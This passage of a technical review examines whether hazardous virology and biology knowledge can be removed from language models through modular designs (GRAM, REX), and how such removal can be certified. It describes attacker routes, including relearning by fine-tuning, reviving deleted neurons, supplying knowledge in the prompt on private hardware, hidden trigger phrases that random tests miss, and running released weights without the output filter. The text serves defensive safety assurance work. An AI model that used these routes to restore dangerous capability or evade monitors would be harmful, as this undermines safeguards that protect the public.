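Part of the second trend comes from the test's design. The attacker always had half a million tokens, while the training data grew with the model. The attacker's tokens therefore equalled about a fifth of the original data on each subject at 50 million weights, but only about one part in 500 at 5 billion. Roland and colleagues expect relearning to recover less at larger sizes for this reason. They also ran the two largest sizes only once each, and a change in how the 5-billion-weight run accumulated gradients left its virology score higher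 than they had intended.

Another caveat is that the scores are relative to each model's unrestricted twin. Roland and colleagues note in their summary that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A 5-billion-weight model without its cybersecurity module can be further behind its twin than a small model is behind its own, and still be better at cybersecurity than the small model.

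### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

The methods so far require training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start from mixture-of-experts models that already contain the knowledge. Their method, REX, which dates from October 2026, works as follows for biology:

1. Find the eight experts in each layer that biology text uses most in excess of general text. Copy them as new experts and weaken the originals.
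2. Continue training. Among the experts, biology text updates only the new ones and general text only the original ones. General text can't use the new experts, and extra terms in the loss steer biology text towards them.
3. Delete the new experts.
4. Clean up what remains with a light dose of RMU.

The update rule resembles selective gradient masking, but here it can only control new learning. Any biology knowledge already in the original experts and attention layers stays there unless it fades. Both kinds of text also update the router.

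Jin and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. After step 2, the model Intern-S2 scored 79.4%. Deleting the new experts lowered its score to 64.3%. As a control, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts in five separate trials, and the average score was 78.9%. The drop therefore came from deleting these particular experts rather than from the loss of capacity. General knowledge scores were nearly the same after the two kinds of deletion, at 82.3% and 82.4%.

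Still, 64.3% is far above guessing. The deletion removed a little over a quarter of the model's advantage over chance, and the clean-up did most of the rest, bringing the score to 29.6%. Since RMU is the type of method that relearning tests usually defeat, the important question is what happens after more training. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, from which they had removed the life-science parts:

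| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Deleted, then cleaned up | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Deleted, cleaned up, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Deleted, cleaned up, new experts put back for fine-tuning, then deleted again | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Clean-up alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
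| Clean-up alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

The fifth row shows the headline results, a rise from 32.4% to 42.8% on Qwen3.5 and from 29.6% to 55.0% on Intern-S2. These results apply when a developer puts the new experts back, fine-tunes the complete model and deletes the experts before release. Jin and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to the router, which sends biology-related text to the new experts, so deleting them also removes the fine-tuning updates.

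Someone who downloads the stripped model has no such experts to put back, and the fourth row gives the closest evidence about that person's situation. On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning returned the score almost exactly to its level before the clean-up. The simplest reading is that fine-tuning undid the clean-up but not the deletion. On Gemma 4, part of the clean-up also survived.

The fine-tuning data left out life science, so the model can't have learned much biology from it. Most of the rise must come from knowledge that was still in the weights, which makes fine-tuning on unrelated text a useful test of whether knowledge was removed.

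Jin and colleagues also report that putting the new experts back into the cleaned-up Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, and conclude that the knowledge is stored in those experts. This conclusion seems too strong, because the same model scored 62.9% without them before the clean-up, so the other weights held much of the knowledge too. The new experts may raise the score partly by supplying biology knowledge and partly by letting the model bypass damage from the clean-up.

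The study included no attack with biology data and no comparison model that had never learned biology, which would be very expensive to train at this size. Without such a model, it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining 55.0% comes from general knowledge and good guessing, and how much from biology that the method failed to move.

### What a relearning test proves

Let c(a, θ) be the amount of training that procedure a needs to bring a model with weights θ up to a chosen level on the removed subject. An attacker will use the cheapest procedure there is, so the cost that matters is

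c*(θ) = minₐ c(a, θ)

Each test of a single procedure gives an upper limit on c*. The result for the Wikipedia model shows that 92 million biology tokens are enough to restore its biology knowledge, but an attacker might need fewer. A quick recovery is therefore conclusive evidence against removal, while a slow one shows only how much training the tested procedures needed.

Some obvious procedures remain untried. If a deleted neuron's input and output weights are all zero, its gradients are also zero, so ordinary fine-tuning never revives it. An attacker could regain the capacity by first setting those weights to small random values. This would probably matter little where only one in 64 neurons was deleted, but a careful tester would try it, and would also tune the learning rate and data mixture separately for each model.

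Since fine-tuning also teaches new knowledge, the best baseline is c(a, θ₀), the effort procedure a requires on θ₀, the weights of a model trained without the data. If c(a, θ) is about equal to c(a, θ₀), whatever remained in θ did not help procedure a. Shilov et al. and Roland et al. made this comparison, which is the main strength of their evidence. The comparison model must also be about as capable in general as the tested model, or its slower learning may have another cause.

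Real attackers could use more than the half a million tokens tested, which is very little for anyone who can download the weights and collect virology papers. Roland and colleagues reply that a much larger budget would partly restore the subject even in a filtered model. That is fair, but it changes the claim to say that an attacker needs roughly as much training as it would take to teach virology to a model that had never seen it, rather than that a determined attacker can't recover it. Their tests also don't establish whether the method still matches filtering beyond half a million tokens. The Wikipedia experiment used 92 million tokens, but on a much smaller model.

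### Knowledge the model can get elsewhere

Comparison with a filtered model cannot show whether the filtered model is itself safe, because a capable model might work out the missing virology from the general biology left in its training data. Cloud and colleagues warn that removing every text about bioweapons may leave enough general biology to reconstruct the dangerous parts, while removing all biology makes the model useless for the subject. They argue that routing could in principle isolate a narrower ability than any filter can, although they accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on the same knowledge. Anthropic goes further, saying that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

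The REX results show entanglement in practice. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on ordinary biology and health questions after the deletion and clean-up, compared with 85.8% after the clean-up alone. On all other subjects the difference was one point. Jin and colleagues treat the loss as knowledge removed along with the target, but a hospital using the model might consider it damage.

A user can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as data filtering is, and present it as one layer of defence among several. A reader of the forum post on GRAM by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues similarly asked whether the method stays useful once models can learn continually and rederive the missing knowledge. A defender of GRAM replied that the question applies equally to data filtering, and that both remain worthwhile. Feeding a model millions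 of tokens of virology takes computation that an unrestricted model would not need. The developer of a closed model can also watch for such prompts and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions.

The second half of that reply holds only if the developer runs the model. Once the stripped weights are public, anyone can give the model the virology papers on their own computer, where nobody else will read the prompt.

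## Combining evidence into an assurance argument

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It starts from a top claim and breaks it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for one proof, measurement or inspection to support. It also lists the assumptions behind each step, so readers can work out what would follow if one were false.

Breaking the argument into separate claims prevents strong evidence for one claim from being mistaken for evidence for another. *Toward High-Assurance AI* proposes a ladder that separates claims about execution, bounded properties and safety in the real world. For example, a log proving that a server ran the approved weights would support a claim about execution, but not a claim that those weights are safe.

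### A case for the removable virology module

For GRAM, the top claim might be that the model with its virology module off helps users with virology no more than an equally capable model trained without virology papers. The claim might also cover anyone who trains the model further on up to half a million tokens of virology text.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: the module adds nothing when its switch is 0 | Proof from the architecture, and inspection of the code that runs the model | The software sets the switch to 0, and the module's values stay finite |
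| Functional: the remaining network predicts virology papers no better than the comparison model | Losses of both models on unseen papers, with probes and ablations as extra checks | The papers represent what users might ask, and the models are equally capable in general |
| Persistence (weakest support): the functional claim survives the stated amount of training | Relearning tests on both models | No other training procedure within the budget works much better than those tested |

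The persistence claim is the weakest because relearning tests cover only a few of the ways to use half a million tokens. The developer can account for instruction tuning and reinforcement learning by repeating the tests on the final weights, but more testing cannot rule out a better attack. A developer who keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning could instead rely on a claim about access control, which would need its own evidence.

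The functional claim also has a gap, because the top claim is about the help a model can give, while the evidence measures only its loss on papers. Experts could grade the model's answers to virology questions to measure this help more directly, but this works only for models large enough to give useful answers.

The top claim fails if any sub-claim fails. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of error at 1% for the structural claim, 5% for the functional claim and 30% for the persistence claim. The chance that at least one is wrong is then between 30% and 36%, however the errors are related. A perfect structural proof would lower the upper bound only to 35%, so further work should go into the persistence claim.

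### What a run of passed tests proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the inputs from some source. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the failure rate were above about 3/n, a run of n passes would occur less than 5% of the time. This is what it means to be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. A thousand passes support a limit of 0.3%, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

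The tests have to be independent draws from the source, so a thousand rewordings of one question count as closer to one test than to a thousand.

Estimating an average takes far fewer tests than detecting a rare failure. If the difference in loss between two models varies from paper to paper with a standard deviation of 0.2, a thousand papers are enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.01. But tests on those papers could easily miss a failure that affects one input in ten thousand.

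The 3/n rule does not bound the failure rate under attack, because an adversary does not have to draw inputs at random. Suppose a model reveals dangerous virology only after a certain ten-token phrase. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁵ such phrases, so three million random prompts would almost certainly all pass. For someone who knows the phrase, the failure rate is 100%. Even without a hidden phrase, an attacker who can send a million random prompts has a 63% chance of triggering a failure that occurs once in a million.

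The rule also fails if the developer used the tests to improve the model. In the simplest case, the developer trains 20 versions and releases one that passes. If each version has a failure rate of 3/n and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Allowing for the 20 attempts raises the limit to about 6/n, which doubles the number of tests needed. No correction of this kind works if the developer trained the model on the test questions, because the model may have learned only those answers.

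*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy aviation's requirements, because no finite test set can certify correctness over a large input space. Formal verification is the usual alternative. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) considers it intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. That limit is too pessimistic, given the image networks that verifiers handled in 2026. But the paper's other objection, that outsiders cannot apply formal verification to closed commercial models, still holds unless the developer shares the weights.

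### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published some of the most detailed guidance on certifying learned components. Issue 02 of its concept paper dates from March 2024. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

Binding rules are still being developed. EASA's first regulatory proposal dates from November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves generative AI for later (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*), so a language model such as GRAM would fall outside it. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period had closed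 in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

EASA's terms of reference base this rulemaking on Issue 02, whose objectives for "learning assurance" therefore give a good idea of what applicants will have to show. Five of them bear on architectural properties:

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Claim it could support |
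|---|---|---|
| LM-01 | Describe the model's architecture, including any sub-models | Structural |
| LM-10 | Check the trained model's behaviour against its requirements | Functional, if the requirements include the property |
| LM-06 | Document pruning, quantization and similar changes, and assess their effects | Persistence |
| IMP-06 | Verify that conversion for the target hardware has not harmed the model's listed properties | Persistence |
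| RU-03 | Analyse the unused functions of a bought-in model and prepare to deactivate them | Structural and functional |

None of these objectives explicitly requires evidence that a design property survived training. IMP-06 comes closest in wording, and EASA expects applicants to need formal methods or similar techniques to meet it, but it covers only what happens to the model after training. A developer could describe a removable module under LM-01 and never test whether training had put the intended knowledge in that module. To close this gap, the developer would have to list the functional claim as a requirement, which LM-10 would then cover. RU-03 calls for unused functions to be deactivated but does not mention checking whether other parts of the network can still perform them.

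Issue 02 avoids some persistence problems by excluding systems that keep learning in operation. It also warns that changing a model after a poor test result may invalidate the test data, in which case the developer needs a new independent set.

Applicants should also provide a bound on how much worse the model could perform on new data than on its training data. One formula in the guidance limits this gap to

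√((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of training examples, d measures how flexible the model is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With d = 1 million, n = 10 million and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.55. A model that made no errors in training could then still be wrong on 55% of new inputs. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and suggests bounds from a large separate test set instead, which brings back the limits of testing.

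EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness but limited to "local evaluations" so far. A final review is meant to increase confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour. The review checks, among other things, that the tests cover every pair of operating parameters, such as brightness and camera blur. Pairwise coverage could miss a fault that appears only when three parameters take particular values together.

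As of August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were also preparing ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, and aimed to publish it in June 2026.

The EU's AI Act, to which EASA's proposal responds, is more general. It requires high-risk systems to have technical documentation, human oversight and appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It does not specifically require evidence that an architectural property survived training either.

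### Enforcing the boundary outside the network

Another option is to assume the network may do anything and put the safeguard around it. The Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to test new controllers on safety-critical machines, has three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, a simple safe controller can take over, and a safety monitor controls switching between them.

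Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, apply this architecture to neural networks. They run the network under an ordinary operating system, which they treat as untrustworthy. The monitor, the safe controller and the connections to sensors and motors run in a separate domain on the same chip. A hypervisor, a small program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, keeps the two domains apart. The monitor can disconnect the network if it produces a dangerous command, answers too late or is compromised by a cyberattack. The researchers tested the design on a rover and on a pendulum that has to balance upright, and found that falling back to the safe controller helped prevent faults caused by the network.

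This argument does not depend on the network's weights, so retraining cannot invalidate it. The certifier has to examine the other parts instead. The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. For simple machines, engineers can calculate a region from which recovery is certain, but they also have to allow for delay. If a rover moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to switch and needs 0.2 metres to brake, the monitor must act at least 0.3 metres before an obstacle. The switching rule needs its own justification, because switching back and forth between two controllers can make a machine unstable. The isolation that the hypervisor provides also needs justification.

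EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

For virology, the safe controller could be a program that refuses to answer, and the monitor could be a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. A pendulum's monitor can detect danger from a few measurements, but no formula identifies a dangerous virology answer. The filter would therefore probably be another trained network, and the certifier would have to establish its error rate against people who try to deceive it. The network behind the filter would also remain uncertified. It may still contain all its virology knowledge, and anyone who obtains the weights can run them without the filter.

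### A proof about every future dose

A small medical example shows how a proof about trained weights can become part of a claim about a whole system. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Every 12 hours it reads the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and picks a dose.

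The top claim is that the concentration never exceeds a limit C, however many doses the patient receives. Ordinary verifiers cannot prove this directly because they examine one decision at a time. Sirman and colleagues therefore looked for a property of single decisions that would be sufficient. In their model of the body, the peak concentration from one dose is proportional to its size, so a dose D adds at most kD for some constant k. The property is

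c + k · f(c) ≤ C for every concentration c from 0 to C

where f(c) is the dose that the network chooses. If C is 20, c is 14 and k is 0.01 per milligram, the network may give at most 600 milligrams. The condition is linear in the dose, which allows the verifier Marabou to check it on the trained weights.

The rest of the proof is by induction, in the proof assistant Rocq. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit C up to the next dose, and is c when that dose is given. The doses are far enough apart that every earlier one has already peaked, so their combined contribution can only fall from c. The new dose adds at most C − c, so the total stays within C until the following dose.

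The Rocq proof holds for any function f with the stated property, whether or not f is a neural network, so retraining requires repeating only the verifier's check. This is a good pattern for persistence claims in general, because only one short condition depends on the weights.

The system-level assumptions are much harder to defend. The model treats the body as a single volume and the drug as an oral dose, but doctors usually give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The verifier also takes each patient's absorption and elimination rates as fixed, although kidney damage would slow elimination during treatment. The published theorem's running total includes only the doses the controller gives, not any drug already in the patient's blood. The same induction should cover that drug if the controller reads the full measured concentration.

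The proof also assumes that the link between the two proof systems is sound. Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the whole proof. Because Marabou could not handle the exact inequality, Sirman and colleagues split the check in two. Within 1% of the limit, the network only has to output a dose below a tiny threshold, and the proof treats that dose as zero.

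Finally, the certificate covers only overdoses. A network that always chose a dose of zero would satisfy the property but leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, because they built it to demonstrate the method.
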